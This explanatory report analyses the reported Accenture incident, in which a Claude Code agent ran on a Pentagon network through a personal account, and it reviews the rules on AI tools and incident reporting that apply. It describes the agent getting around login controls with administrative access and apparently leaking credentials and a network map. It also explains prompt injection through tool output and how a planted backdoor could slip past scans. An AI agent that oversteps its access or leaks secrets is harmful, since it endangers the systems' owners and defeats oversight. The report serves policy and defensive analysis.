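# The Accenture Claude Code leak: its consequences for Pentagon AI-tool policy and contractors

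## What WIRED reported about the Pentagon system and the AI agent

On 29 October 2026, Vittoria Elliott reported in WIRED, citing unnamed sources, that a worker at the consulting firm Accenture had connected a sensitive US Department of Defense (Pentagon) system to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's AI tool for writing and running software. The tool ran on the department's network for two months and appears to have sent login credentials to an outside website. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit, and the department says it does not comment on its networks.

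Accenture holds more than $3.5 billion in federal contracts, nearly $605 million of them with the Defense Department, according to spending records that WIRED cited. The figures appear in *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Pentagon System to Personal Claude Code Account* (2026), the small news site Bot Mutiny's detailed account of the WIRED article. Most of the federal rules that bear on the episode were in force before WIRED published its article, so dates matter in judging what the article changed.

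### The network, the information and the tool

The system runs on the Non-classified Internet Protocol Router Network, or NIPRNet, which carries the department's everyday unclassified traffic. NIPRNet supports a data service that handles e-mail, web services and file transfer and gives users protected access to the public internet, according to *SBU IP*, an archived page from the Defense Information Systems Agency. The network is heavily secured, but it is connected to the public internet. Two other networks carry classified information, SIPRNet up to the Secret level and JWICS for Top Secret. Both are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the internet.

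The National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* defines CUI as unclassified information that law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to safeguard or to share only within limits. The regulation behind the program, which eCFR (2016) reproduces, sets one standard for the whole executive branch. It also applies to organizations, including contractors, that operate federal information systems on an agency's behalf. WIRED's examples of CUI include information about critical infrastructure, nuclear submarine propulsion and vulnerabilities to chemical and biological terrorism, though this system did not necessarily hold information of those kinds.

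Claude Code is a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code and uses other software with little step-by-step direction. Anthropic's *Overview* describes it as a tool that reads a body of code, edits files, runs commands and connects to a developer's other software. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a user asks the agent to fix a fault in a login feature. The agent finds the relevant files, reads several of them, makes coordinated edits, runs tests to check the fix and, if the user asks, commits the changes, which saves them in the project's shared record.

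According to Anthropic's *Claude Code* page, the agent requires explicit permission before it modifies files or runs commands. Because the user grants that permission, the check protects users from their own agent but does little for a network owner when the user has already decided to let the agent onto the network.

Most versions of Claude Code need a subscription, which a private person can buy. With a personal account, the agreement is between that person and Anthropic. The Defense Department's administrators cannot see what passes through the account, and they cannot close it. A government-authorized account runs through a service whose security the department has reviewed and accepted for a stated kind of information, and administrators control who gets in. The AI model underneath may be the same in both cases. What differs is where the data goes and who can watch it. Data does leave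 the building either way, because the model that directs a tool like Claude Code normally runs on remote servers, and those servers receive the text that the agent reads. (Claude has a complication of its own: the department currently bars its staff from using it.)

### From the login to the discovery

According to WIRED, the worker wanted an AI agent to write and deploy code. The coding environment belonged to a secure, centralized system that several intelligence agencies use. Matt Triner, founder of the Washington IT consultancy Hunter Strategy, told WIRED that government contractors face pressure to deliver faster and more cheaply. Nobody has said whether that pressure affected this worker.

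The worker gave the agent their own login credentials so that it could write code and set up cloud servers automatically. According to Constantin's (2026) retelling of the article in *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network*, this gave the agent administrative access, the power to change a system as well as use it, and let it get around the normal login controls. Those controls are meant to tie each action to an identified person, but when an agent uses a person's credentials, the system records its actions as that person's. The security newsletter Cyberpresso reported in *An Accenture Contractor Reportedly Let a Personal Claude Agent Loose* that the agent saved its code under the worker's identity. That may help explain why two months went by.

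The agent also needed internet access to do its work. When it connected, it appears to have sent the worker's credentials, passwords and a map of NIPRNet to a third-party website. A network map shows which systems exist and how they connect. *美媒曝五角大楼安全事故* (2026), from the Chinese news portal Ifeng (凤凰网), reports that the transfer happened while the agent was connecting to external tools.

WIRED withheld the website's name to avoid exposing the Pentagon system further. It reported that the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had earlier flagged the site as high risk because of a flaw that could let hackers inject instructions into a coding agent and steal credentials. Such attacks work because an agent receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text. If a web page or a tool's reply contains an instruction, the agent may carry it out, using whatever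 access its user has given it.

The article reports both facts but does not establish that hackers tricked the agent. Cyberpresso notes that the exact cause of the transfer is unclear and that there is no evidence that attackers exploited the flaw. A coding agent can also disclose a password without an attacker involved, if an outside service requests one during a task and the agent has access to it.

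After two months, someone identified the agent's access and patched the vulnerability. WIRED's sources say that Accenture's staff did not at first treat the matter as severe or urgent, and that the company did not initially report it to the government. Accenture says it complied fully with its legal and contractual obligations.

### How firm the account is

People WIRED did not name supplied nearly every detail in that sequence, including the worker's purpose, the personal account, the credentials, the administrative access, the two months and the unhurried response. At least one of them asked for anonymity because they were not authorized to speak to the press.

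The number of sources for each claim is less clear. Bot Mutiny and Constantin cite a single source for the claim that the credentials were handed over, while Cyberpresso cites "sources". All three cite more than one source for the claim that Accenture did not at first report the incident. WIRED describes one person as "aware of the incident", which could describe an engineer who read the logs or a colleague who heard about it afterwards.

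WIRED words its most serious claim more cautiously than the rest, saying that the agent "appears" to have sent the credentials and the map. Retellings have mostly kept the hedge. Antipov (2026), in *Один сотрудник, один агент, 2 месяца и административные права*, a Russian trade-press account, says the passwords may have gone to an outside site. In WIRED's strongest quotation, a source called the incident "100 percent a national security threat", but the danger the source described, a stranger logging in without anyone knowing, depended on the third-party software having been compromised. The same source thought the timing especially bad because of the American conflict with Iran.

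When WIRED pressed Accenture, the company did not dispute that something had happened that could be called an incident. But it has not confirmed the personal account, the credentials or the transfer, and it says publicly that the allegations lack merit. The Defense Department has neither confirmed nor denied any of the allegations. Any more specific account of what happened therefore relies on an anonymous source.

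The amount of coverage doesn't add much either. Constantin states that The Next Web, which ran the piece, had not independently verified WIRED's report, and the other press accounts draw on the same report. The five retellings are useful mainly for checking what WIRED claimed, and they agree on the main events.

### What is not public

Several facts that would settle how serious the incident was have not come out:

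- The name of the system. The description (centralized, used by several intelligence agencies, holding CUI) suggests that a good deal of sensitive material may sit in one place, but it does not show how much of that material the worker's credentials could open.
- The months of the incident. WIRED's sources say only that it happened earlier in 2026. A two-month run that ended before 29 October must have begun by the end of August, and so before the Pentagon's current instruction on AI in software development took effect on 8 September. Whether the agent was still running on that date is unclear.
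- The website. Without its name, outsiders cannot look up the flaw that NIST flagged or check whether anyone was exploiting it at the time.
- What became of the data. One source told WIRED that it was unclear whether the outside service had kept what it received, and there is no public evidence either way on whether anyone misused it.
- Who discovered the agent, and how. An alert from the department's own monitoring would say something quite different about its defenses than a chance remark by a colleague.
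- How the worker had set the agent's permissions. An agent that asks before each command leaves a person some chance to notice a password on its way out. An agent with standing approval does not.

### Why a leak from an unclassified network could matter

No one has reported that hackers entered a classified network or that anyone used the worker's credentials after the transfer. The experts who spoke to WIRED described what could follow from such a leak and two ways it could happen.

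The first is aggregation. Jake Williams, a former hacker for the National Security Agency who now teaches at the security advisory firm IANS, explained that pieces of CUI can add up to something the government would classify. 凤凰网 gives the example of hazardous materials. Their location and the weak points of the buildings that store them may each be unclassified, but a person who has both has something close to a plan of attack. A centralized system makes this worse because it already holds much of the information in one place.

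The reported transfer consisted of credentials, passwords and a map, but no documents from the system. For aggregation to do harm, the website or someone who broke into it would have had to keep the credentials, and an intruder would then have had to log in and collect material before anyone shut the credentials off. If the patch included new passwords, as it normally would, any stolen ones would have stopped working that day, so the worrying period is the two months before it. The map would shorten an intruder's search, and unlike a password, it cannot be reset. Triner told WIRED that it could help an attacker see "where the crown jewels are."

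The second mechanism is tampered code. Developers often test tools on NIPRNet before moving them to SIPRNet or JWICS. An air gap keeps out attackers who come over the internet, but not software that the department itself carries across. An attacker with stolen credentials could enter the test environment, plant a backdoor (a hidden way in, or a hidden function) in a tool due to move to a classified network, and wait for the transfer. Williams said such code could behave normally on NIPRNet and then "do something malicious and undisclosed in a SIPR network".

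This attack requires more to go wrong than aggregation does. The attacker needs working credentials, a tool that is on its way to a classified network, and a review that misses the change. Once inside, the code could corrupt data or disable a system, but it would have trouble sending anything out because the air gap works in both directions. How seriously to take the risk depends largely on the review, and Williams was not reassuring about it. The government uses static application security testing, which scans code for flaws without running it. These scans are designed to find mistakes, and a deliberate backdoor may not resemble one. For example, a function that grants access under some rare condition can be well-formed code. Williams thought the scans could also miss logic problems introduced when code is generated.

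That last point applies even if no hacker was involved. AI systems produce code far faster than people, which leaves reviewers with more to read. According to WIRED, an agent with administrative access spent two months saving code into a system that intelligence agencies share, and neither Accenture nor the department has said how much it wrote or whether anyone has since reviewed it.

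## How the Pentagon, Accenture, Anthropic and lawmakers responded

Accenture, the Defense Department and Anthropic each gave WIRED a short reply for its article of 29 October. None of them appears to have published a fuller response by 6 December 2026. No members of Congress seem to have commented publicly on the episode.

### Accenture's denial

An Accenture spokesperson told WIRED that the allegations "were thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit" and that the company had fully met its legal and contractual obligations. When WIRED pressed for more, Accenture would not say who had conducted the investigation and did not dispute that some kind of incident had occurred. InternetUA's *Claude з правами адміна* (2026), a Ukrainian account that draws on WIRED at second hand, notes both points.

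Accenture's broad denial is hard to test because it could cover everything in the article or only the most serious allegations. If the worker did connect a personal account but investigators concluded that no credentials had left the network, Accenture could deny a leak and still have had an incident. Alternatively, the company may reject the whole story but have chosen not to dispute the word "incident". No public information shows which explanation is correct.

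"Independently" is just as hard to judge without the investigator's name. A law firm that Accenture hired might qualify, and so might a team of its own auditors from outside the project. In InternetUA's version, Accenture ran the investigation itself, but the original English statement doesn't identify the investigator. The name matters because ruling out a transfer of passwords to an outside website would require checking records of what left NIPRNet, and the department probably holds the most complete ones. If the investigators saw those records, somebody in government knew about the matter; otherwise, their finding on the transfer is weaker than it sounds.

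Accenture spoke of the investigation as finished, so it was over before WIRED published and cannot count as a consequence of the article.

The claim about legal obligations does not necessarily contradict WIRED's sources, who said that Accenture did not *initially* report the breach to the government. The company may have reported it later, or may have decided that nothing had happened that it was obliged to report. Matt Triner, an IT consultant whom WIRED interviewed, called an incident like the one described "absolutely one that would need to be reported," according to Bot Mutiny. He also said that contractors who disclose incidents often face penalties, including the possible loss of contracts, which gives a company a reason to define "incident" narrowly. But Triner was judging the events as WIRED described them, and Accenture disputes that description.

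Accenture made no commitments in its reply. It did not offer to publish the findings, review the code that the agent reportedly saved, or change its own rules on AI tools. Accenture Federal Services, the arm that works for the US government, did get a new security chief in the same month, Nathaniel Parker from BCG Federal. But Edwards (2026) reported the appointment in *Nathaniel Parker Joins Accenture Federal Services as CISO* on 7 October, three weeks before the article.

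### The size of Accenture's government business

WIRED took its totals for Accenture's contracts from USAspending.gov, the government's public database of federal spending. By those totals, the Defense Department accounts for nearly $605 million, about a sixth of the company's federal business.

The defense figure looks low beside some of Accenture's individual awards:

- In September 2026 the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, announced an Army contract of about $480 million for a system to manage tasks and correspondence across the department.
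- Accenture also won a five-year task order worth up to $821 million to help integrate the War Data Platform, the Pentagon's main data and analytics program, according to DefenseScoop's *Post-Advana rebrand, Accenture selected for $821M War Data Platform integration deal*.
- The largest is an order for the Army Corps of Engineers' IT, which Bloomberg Government's *Accenture Retains $1.4 Billion IT Award to Support Army Corps* (2026) covered in June, after the Government Accountability Office (GAO) turned down a rival's protest.

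Together these come to about $2.7 billion. Differences in counting could explain much of the gap between that total and the $605 million. An announcement usually gives the most a contract could pay over its life, while a spending database also tracks the money committed so far. The General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of other agencies, awarded the Army Corps order, so a total sorted by awarding agency might not count that order as defense work. Which measure WIRED used is unclear from press accounts of its article. The $605 million is probably a low estimate of how much Pentagon work Accenture does.

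These awards also give the department a practical reason to be careful about punishing the company as a whole. Whatever sanctions the rules allow, it would be slow and expensive to replace Accenture while it is replacing one department-wide system and integrating another. Accenture is still seeking government AI work. On 30 November, according to the Targeted News Service, which distributes press releases, Accenture Federal Services announced a laboratory with the data company Databricks to bring agentic technology to government agencies. The press release is marketing and cannot show how the Pentagon regards the company, but Accenture would probably not have issued it if it expected to lose its federal business soon.

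### The Pentagon's refusal to comment

The Defense Department's spokesperson declined to discuss the matter, citing a practice of not commenting on "the status of its networks or systems." The spokesperson did not say whether the department knew about the agent before WIRED asked, whether Accenture ever reported it, or whether the worker still has access, and did not promise an inquiry.

The department's refusal should not be read as an admission. A rule like this only works if spokespeople follow it every time, because if they denied only the false reports, their silence would confirm the true ones. Security is another plausible reason for the refusal here, since an official statement on whether the system was now safe could help an attacker.

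Still, federal agencies can discuss such incidents when they choose to. Earlier the same month, the FBI removed an Accenture contractor after a missed security patch led to a breach, and the bureau's cyber chief publicly blamed the contractor for not installing an available fix (DiMolfetta, 2026, *FBI removes Accenture contractor after missed security patch led to breach*, 6 October). The hacking group ShinyHunters had gained access to details of thousands of FBI employees. The bureau may have been more open because criminals already had the information and the employees needed to know. Nobody has shown that an outsider used the worker's credentials on NIPRNet, so the Pentagon has been under less pressure to explain itself.

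The silence leaves other contractors without official word on whether the conduct WIRED described took place, or how the department would treat it if it did.

### Anthropic's usage policy

Anthropic directed WIRED to its usage policy, the rules on what people may do with its products. The article quoted two of the prohibitions. Users may not "interfere with the operation of military bases and related infrastructure", and they may not "bypass security controls such as authentication systems, endpoint protection, or monitoring tools without authorization". (Endpoint protection is security software on individual computers.)

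The clause on military bases fits the episode poorly. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* places it in a section on critical infrastructure that also covers destroying or disrupting power grids and water treatment plants. No one has reported that the agent disrupted anything.

The clause on security controls comes closer to applying, since WIRED's source says the agent got around the normal login process. Whether it did so "without authorization" depends on whose permission counts. The worker had valid credentials and handed them over willingly. But several other rules in the same section refer to authorization by the system's owner, which here would be the government, and the government bars its own staff from using Claude. On that reading, if WIRED's account is right, the worker broke the rule. Even so, the rule was aimed at a different kind of user. When Anthropic added the section in 2025, it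 called the prohibited activities malicious, and nobody has accused this worker of wanting anything worse than help with code.

A plainer rule further down the current policy makes users responsible for ensuring that the agents they deploy follow the policy, including when they act through tools, browsers and connected systems. A user therefore cannot answer a complaint by saying that the agent chose to send the password. Anthropic's reply to WIRED is consistent with this rule because it focuses on the account holder's conduct. The company did not confirm that the account existed or that anyone had broken the policy.

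An older version of the policy governed enforcement both during the incident and on the day of the article. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, preserves the wording in *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement*. If Anthropic learned of a violation, it could throttle, suspend or terminate the user's access, and block or alter the model's output. Under the version in force since 12 November, Anthropic can act when it only suspects a violation, and can also issue a warning or limit access. Banned users may not return through another account.

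All of these measures apply to the account. Closing it would have stopped the agent but would not have recovered a password already sent to another website. The policy sets no fine and gives Anthropic no power over the worker's employer. Each step is at Anthropic's discretion, because the policy uses the word "may." The section on computer networks does not commit Anthropic to warn the owner of a network that a user has put at risk. Anthropic does promise elsewhere in the policy to report its findings to the authorities when it detects child sexual abuse material.

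Anthropic would also have had to notice the use. Its Safeguards Team monitors use of its products for violations, but a subscriber who asks Claude Code to write software and start cloud servers is using it for its ordinary purpose. The team would have needed a clue in the text, such as the name of a military system, to distinguish this customer from others. It is unknown whether the team saw one, and the press accounts of Anthropic's reply mention no action against the account.

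Anthropic published the new policy as its yearly revision on 8 October, three weeks before WIRED's article, and it took effect two weeks after the article. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the changes clarify existing rules, and the revision draws on misuse in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance.

### Congress and investigators

By 6 December, no member of Congress appears to have published a letter about the episode or raised it in a hearing. A bipartisan Senate bill on the Pentagon's large AI contractors and a GAO audit of the Pentagon's oversight of AI are related, but both came too early to be responses. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reported on the bill on 8 October, and GAO released its audit on 14 October.

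No inspector general's inquiry or contract suspension has come to light either. The accounts by Bot Mutiny and Constantin mention no Justice Department case or disclosure to Accenture's investors, but both accounts appeared within two days of WIRED's article and could hardly have covered actions that take longer.

How much this silence means depends on the kind of action. A formal suspension of Accenture would be difficult to hide, because the government publishes a list of companies it has barred from new contracts. Removing a single worker might leave no public trace. Inspectors general often say nothing about an investigation until it is over. A whistleblower who sues a contractor for defrauding the government must file the case under seal, and the seal lasts at least 60 days. The article appeared 38 days before 6 December, so a suit filed on the day of publication would still be under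 seal.

Lawmakers can also act privately, by asking the department for a closed briefing or writing to it. The timing may have mattered too, because WIRED published while most members of the House were campaigning, five days before the midterm elections of 3 November.

Outsiders would learn least from the lack of an investor disclosure. US securities rules require a company to announce a cyber incident promptly only if it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor's decisions. Accenture's annual revenue is roughly $70 billion, and losing every defense contract in WIRED's total would cost it less than one percent of that. Its report for the quarter that ended on 30 November was not yet due.

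## The September 2026 instruction on AI in military software development

The Pentagon has not said how it would treat the conduct WIRED described, but it has published rules that cover conduct of this kind. The most specific are in *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a department-wide instruction from the Department of War (DoW), numbered DoWI 8430.01. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, signed it on 31 August, and it took effect on 8 September. That was seven weeks before WIRED's article, so the instruction cannot be a response to the article. It may have come too late to apply to the incident.

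Most of the instruction's 37 pages cover ways to buy, build and reuse software faster. Under paragraph 3.6, which covers AI, the department's organizations ("components") should use AI to modernize software and can use it to automate development. A worker who wanted an AI agent to write code therefore wanted something the department now encourages. The problems are the choice of tool and account, and how little supervision the agent reportedly had.

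### What paragraph 3.6 requires

Under the first clause, 3.6.a, developers and their teams remain "fully accountable" for the security, functionality and integrity of code that they generate or modify with AI. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the document suggests personnel could be "on the hook" if things go badly. The instruction sets no penalty, so any punishment would have to come from a contract, a personnel rule or a statute. The same clause keeps the government responsible for the finished work, so an official who accepted an agent's code could not pass all the blame to the contractor.

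Clause 3.6.a also classes AI-written code as "unverified input." Programmers use similar language for text that users type into a web form, which a program has to check before acting on it. A person must review and approve any AI-written change to functions that are critical to security or safety. For other changes, components decide how much human review the risk calls for.

Clause 3.6.c also requires all AI-written code to undergo review and testing about as rigorous as that for hand-written code before it joins the codebase. Reviewers must look for logical errors, subtle bugs, security flaws and licensing problems. This goes beyond the automated scans, which Jake Williams believes could miss logic errors.

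Under 3.6.b, which bans unapproved services, non-public department information may go into a generative AI service only if the service resides on the department's own information systems and the department has approved it for its personnel. That information therefore cannot go into a model on a contractor's private servers, however good the contractor's security is, or into a tool that runs on a department network but is still awaiting approval. The instruction does not define "reside," which leaves some doubt about whether commercial cloud services that the department has authorized qualify.

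The ban extends well beyond secrets to the ordinary working material of a software team. Its examples are code, configuration scripts, infrastructure definitions, schematics and documentation.

For the department's proprietary software, 3.6.d allows components to use only AI tools that have formal authorization and meet the department's AI cybersecurity requirements. The supplier must guarantee by contract that it will not share government data or users' prompts, or use them to train any model outside the department. Designated authorities must also be able to audit and monitor how people use the tool.

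Finally, under 3.6.f, each software effort keeps a record of the models, versions and significant datasets that it used to generate or test software. The record works like a software bill of materials, the list of components inside a program. If a model later turns out to produce a particular flaw, maintainers can find the code that came from it. (Other clauses deal with training for developers and with performance benchmarks and bias checks for AI systems.)

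### The reported conduct, clause by clause

The table assumes that WIRED's account is accurate, which Accenture disputes, and that the instruction applied at the time.

| Clause | Reported conduct | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability (3.6.a) | The agent saved code under the worker's identity | The worker answers for the code, and the government shares responsibility |
| Human approval of critical changes (3.6.a) | The agent wrote code and set up cloud servers with administrative access | Breach if any change affected security and nobody approved it |
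| Non-public information (3.6.b) | The agent worked inside a restricted coding environment through a personal account | Breach |
| Review before code joins the codebase (3.6.c) | The agent saved code into the system for two months | Unknown, because nobody has described any review |
| Authorized tools only (3.6.d) | The worker used a personal account | Breach |
| Guarantee on sharing and training (3.6.d) | The worker's own agreement with Anthropic governed the data | Breach, because the government had no guarantee |
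| Auditing (3.6.d) | The department could not see into the account | Breach |
| Record of models (3.6.f) | No account mentions a record | Probable breach |

The agent would have breached 3.6.b the first time it read a non-public file, even without the reported transfer to an outside website, because Claude Code sends the text it reads over the network to the model, as Anthropic's *Data usage* explains.

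Clause 3.6.b may not cover the reported transfer to the website. The clause restricts what goes into generative AI services, and outsiders cannot tell whether the site is one because WIRED has withheld its name. If it is not, other rules on protecting credentials and CUI would have to cover the transfer.

Elsewhere in the instruction, DoW classes custom code with a military or space application as controlled technical information, a kind of CUI, "at its inception." If the worker's project had such an application, the agent's output needed protection from the moment the model produced it on a company's servers outside the department.

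The clauses on review and records work only if people know which code an AI wrote. In this case the system logged the agent's work as the worker's own, so a colleague reviewing it would have had no reason to apply the AI rules. An audit of an approved tool could reveal the mismatch, but when a developer uses a personal account, the department has to rely on the developer to disclose the AI use.

### What a personal account allows Anthropic to do with data

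Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which took effect on 8 October 2025 and were still current in July 2026, govern individual plans and let Anthropic train its models on customers' inputs and outputs unless they opt out. Previously, Anthropic trained on this data only if users opted in, according to Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025), written for Open Terms Archive. The change covers Claude Code on the Free, Pro and Max plans but not Claude for Government, according to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*. Nobody has reported which setting the worker used.

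Opting out would not have satisfied the Pentagon's instruction, because Anthropic may still train on a conversation if the user gives feedback on it or if Anthropic flags it for safety review. Anthropic might flag a session full of military passwords, for example. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a fairly narrow purpose for flagged material, mainly to improve detection and enforcement, including by training models for its Safeguards team. But the instruction rules out training any outside model.

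A privacy setting is also a weak substitute for a contractual guarantee. The user can change it at any time, and the department could not enforce the agreement because it is not a party to it.

The instruction's guarantee covers sharing as well as training, but the consumer terms offer little protection against sharing. Since 8 July 2026, Anthropic's privacy policy has described in more detail what a third party receives when a user connects an outside service, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. According to a ConductAtlas summary, when a user lets Claude act on their behalf, their inputs and outputs may go to services outside Anthropic's control, and Anthropic takes no responsibility for how those services handle them. The reported transfer of credentials would fit that description. Under the consumer terms, the user bears the risk of using third-party services.

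Anthropic keeps consumer data for five years if the user's privacy setting allows training and for 30 days if it doesn't. Claude Code also stores session transcripts as unencrypted text on the user's machine, for 30 days by default.

If an employee opens an account with a work e-mail address, Anthropic may link it to the organization's account, and an administrator may then monitor and control the employee's account. The employer has no such access to an account opened with a private address.

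This assumes that "personal account" means an individual subscription. A person can also run Claude Code through Anthropic's pay-as-you-go developer service, which falls under commercial terms. Under those terms, Anthropic does not train on prompts or code unless the customer agrees, and the same policy applies to Claude Gov, its government version. A private developer account would still fail the tests of location, approval and auditing.

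### No separate rule for agents

The instruction that took effect on 8 September contains no rule specific to autonomous agents. The nearest is a line in paragraph 3.2 that requires any automation using AI to comply with paragraph 3.6. That paragraph covers AI mainly as a source of code and a place where information might leak, and does not specify which commands an agent may run, whose login it may use or which websites it may contact.

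That leaves a gap if a contractor gives an *approved* agent the same administrative login. The tool would pass the tests in 3.6.b and 3.6.d, and if reviewers checked its code, the arrangement might comply with the whole paragraph. The instruction does require "least privilege," the principle that a program should have only the access it needs, but it lists this among the requirements for the software that teams build. The agent itself arguably counts as department software, since DoW defines "covered software" to include anything operated on the department's behalf, but that seems a stretch for a tool that nobody in the department had authorized. Rules outside this paragraph on sharing credentials may close the gap.

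The department had already given more practical advice on code.mil, its website for software teams. Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, online by May 2026, sets out six levels of autonomy that a team should choose among for each task:

- At Level 0 the AI only gives advice.
- At Level 1 it drafts code or text, and a person applies it.
- At Level 2 it proposes a specific change, with a test plan, for a person to accept or reject.
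- At Level 3 it can run commands inside a restricted environment, with limits and a way to undo the work agreed beforehand.
- At Level 4 it can submit a change for merging but cannot merge it.
- At Level 5 it merges and deploys code by itself. The guidance does not recommend this for most settings and requires executive authorization.

Teams working above Impact Level 2, the lowest sensitivity grade for the department's cloud systems, should start at Level 0 or 1. CUI belongs above Impact Level 2. The agent in WIRED's account saved code into a live system and started servers. If the worker had given it standing approval, the agent was operating at something like Level 5. Even if the worker approved every command, the agent was doing far more than drafting.

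Much of the remaining advice closely fits the reported incident. The page says teams should get their AI tools authorized before trying any of its methods. They should also keep CUI, network addresses and access keys away from AI systems, and give agents narrow permissions that someone regularly reviews. The page warns that attackers can hide instructions in the output of an agent's tools. A flaw in a website that WIRED did not name could reportedly allow this kind of attack. The page also recommends planting fake secrets in test files to see whether an agent leaks them. It lists Claude Code among several tools that can read its suggested configuration files, but the listing is not an approval to use it.

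But this is guidance, mostly phrased as what teams "should" do, and the working group behind it was still debating the six levels. An older Code.mil page has even less authority because a notice marks it as a draft that readers should not yet circulate. *Leading Practices for Code Completion and Generation* warns that prompts involving CUI must not go into commercial generative AI tools. It leaves fully autonomous agents for later guidance because they were not ready for mission-critical work.

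The agent guidance also cites a draft instruction, "DoDI 8430.AA," apparently the forerunner of DoWI 8430.01. According to Code.mil, the draft's record-keeping rule would have covered the "behavioral definitions" of AI systems, meaning the files that set out what an agent may and may not do. The rule in the final instruction lists only models, versions and datasets. If Code.mil described the draft accurately, the department dropped a requirement aimed partly at agents before it published the instruction.

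### Whether the instruction reaches this case

The months of the incident are not public, so the agent may have stopped before the instruction took effect, in which case paragraph 3.6 did not apply to its actions.

The instruction applies to software throughout its life, and all software running on department networks must have machine-readable evidence of its components, build process and security. If any code the agent left behind is still in use, somebody must now supply that evidence, regardless of when the agent wrote it.

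It is also uncertain how the instruction binds Accenture's staff. The instruction applies to the military services, defense agencies and other parts of the department, but does not list contractors. A contractor's duties normally come from its contract and from the conditions its workers accept when they get access to a government network. Elsewhere in the instruction, DoW requires contracts to give the government access to contractors' performance data, but paragraph 3.6 has no similar contract requirement for AI. The component that hired Accenture would have to write the AI rules into the contract, unless the contract already required compliance with department policy as it changed. The contract's terms on this point are not public.

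The instruction's wording suggests that the department meant contractors to follow the rules anyway. Clause 3.6.a refers to "developers" without specifying who employs them, and contractors do a great deal of the department's programming. The ban in 3.6.b applies to the information regardless of who handles it. Since the worker was reportedly on the department's network, officials could also have made compliance a condition of logging in.

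Code.mil instead routes accountability for mixed teams of officials and contractors through contracting officers, program managers and the government's technical leads, "not the individual contractor developer." This is compatible with 3.6.a if the developer answers to the company and the company answers to the officials who oversee the contract. If so, some of those officials may have to explain why an agent ran for two months before anyone stopped it.

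The reported use of the system by several intelligence agencies complicates matters further, because the instruction does not alter the authority of the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees all US intelligence agencies, to protect their information systems. Where the director's rules apply, they stay in force, and a component cannot cite the instruction to avoid them, but this does not exempt intelligence agencies from the instruction. The instruction also gives responsibilities to the head of the National Security Agency, including those that fall on every component, and directs the under secretary for intelligence and security to issue guidance on applying it to defense intelligence. Its passage on sharing code between agencies explicitly recognizes an exemption for intelligence code, but paragraph 3.6 contains no such exemption.

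Which rules apply probably depends on who owns the system. If it belongs to a defense agency, paragraph 3.6 applies, possibly along with extra intelligence rules. If it belongs to a civilian intelligence agency and merely runs on NIPRNet, the director's policies may matter more. WIRED calls it a Pentagon system, which suggests that a defense agency owns it, but has not named the owner.

### The rules that came before

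Even if the agent had stopped running by September, the worker would have had no permission to use it. Under guidance already on Code.mil, teams needed authorization for AI tools through the Risk Management Framework, the department's process for deciding whether it can accept the risk of running a system. That requirement comes from an older instruction, DoDI 8510.01.

Clause 3.6.b relies on earlier rules for its approval test. One is DoDI 8582.01, of 9 December 2019, on the security of outside systems that process the department's unclassified, non-public information. Anthropic's servers would have become such a system as soon as they received files from the worker's coding environment. DoDI 5200.48, the department's instruction on CUI, dates from 6 March 2020, and the government-wide CUI regulation is older. These rules predate today's coding agents, but they apply to information wherever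 it goes, including to a personal AI account.

The department's information office also prohibits unapproved "click-through" licenses, the standard terms that a user accepts by signing up. DoW cites this prohibition alongside a 2016 law on software licensing. The prohibition mainly covers software that the department itself acquires, so it may not apply to a subscription that a contractor's employee bought privately. Anthropic's consumer terms show why a government would want such a rule. They generally limit the company's liability to $100 or six months of the customer's payments, whichever is greater, and require the customer to cover Anthropic's losses from any breach of the terms.

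The date of the incident therefore matters less for the central allegation than for the others, because the rules already prohibited sending non-public information to an unauthorized outside service. Binding requirements for human approval of security-critical AI code and for a record of the models used are harder to find before 8 September, so an agent that finished its work in the spring might not have violated either requirement.

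## The duty to report a cyber incident within 72 hours

WIRED's sources say that Accenture did not at first report the incident to the government. Defense contractors must report cyber incidents within 72 hours, and this rule was in force throughout 2026. But the contract clause that sets the deadline mainly covers contractors' own computer systems, and the system in WIRED's account reportedly belonged to the Pentagon. Accenture may therefore have missed the deadline or may never have been subject to it. People who work on government systems also have separate reporting duties, which would be harder to avoid in this case.

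### The June 2026 document that WIRED cited

According to Bot Mutiny, WIRED wrote that Defense Department employees and federal contractors must report any cybersecurity incident within 72 hours of discovering it. It cited a June 2026 document in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules and notices, on the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchasing.

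The document is almost certainly the proposed rule in FAR Case 2026-001, which the FAR Council, the body that writes the regulation, published on 23 June. The Federal Register's *Information Collection; Paperwork Reduction Act Changes in FAR Case 2026-001* (2026), a companion notice about paperwork published two days later, also fits the description. The notice describes changes that would come "if finalized," and neither document created a duty for anyone.

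The council took comments on the rule until 23 July. The law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) says the council gave no date for a final version. Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026) found no timetable for putting the rule into effect. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) still described the rules as upcoming on 7 October. No final version appears to have come out by 6 December, so the rule has no effective date.

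The 72-hour figure is nevertheless right for defense contractors, because the council took it partly from an existing defense rule. The council's first version, in January 2025, allowed only eight hours. According to Wiley's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Framework as Part of Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026), the council extended the deadline in response to industry comments and to match the defense rule, get more accurate first reports and give contractors time to decide whether an event qualifies. The change would be biggest for contractors to civilian agencies, many of whom have had no comparable duty.

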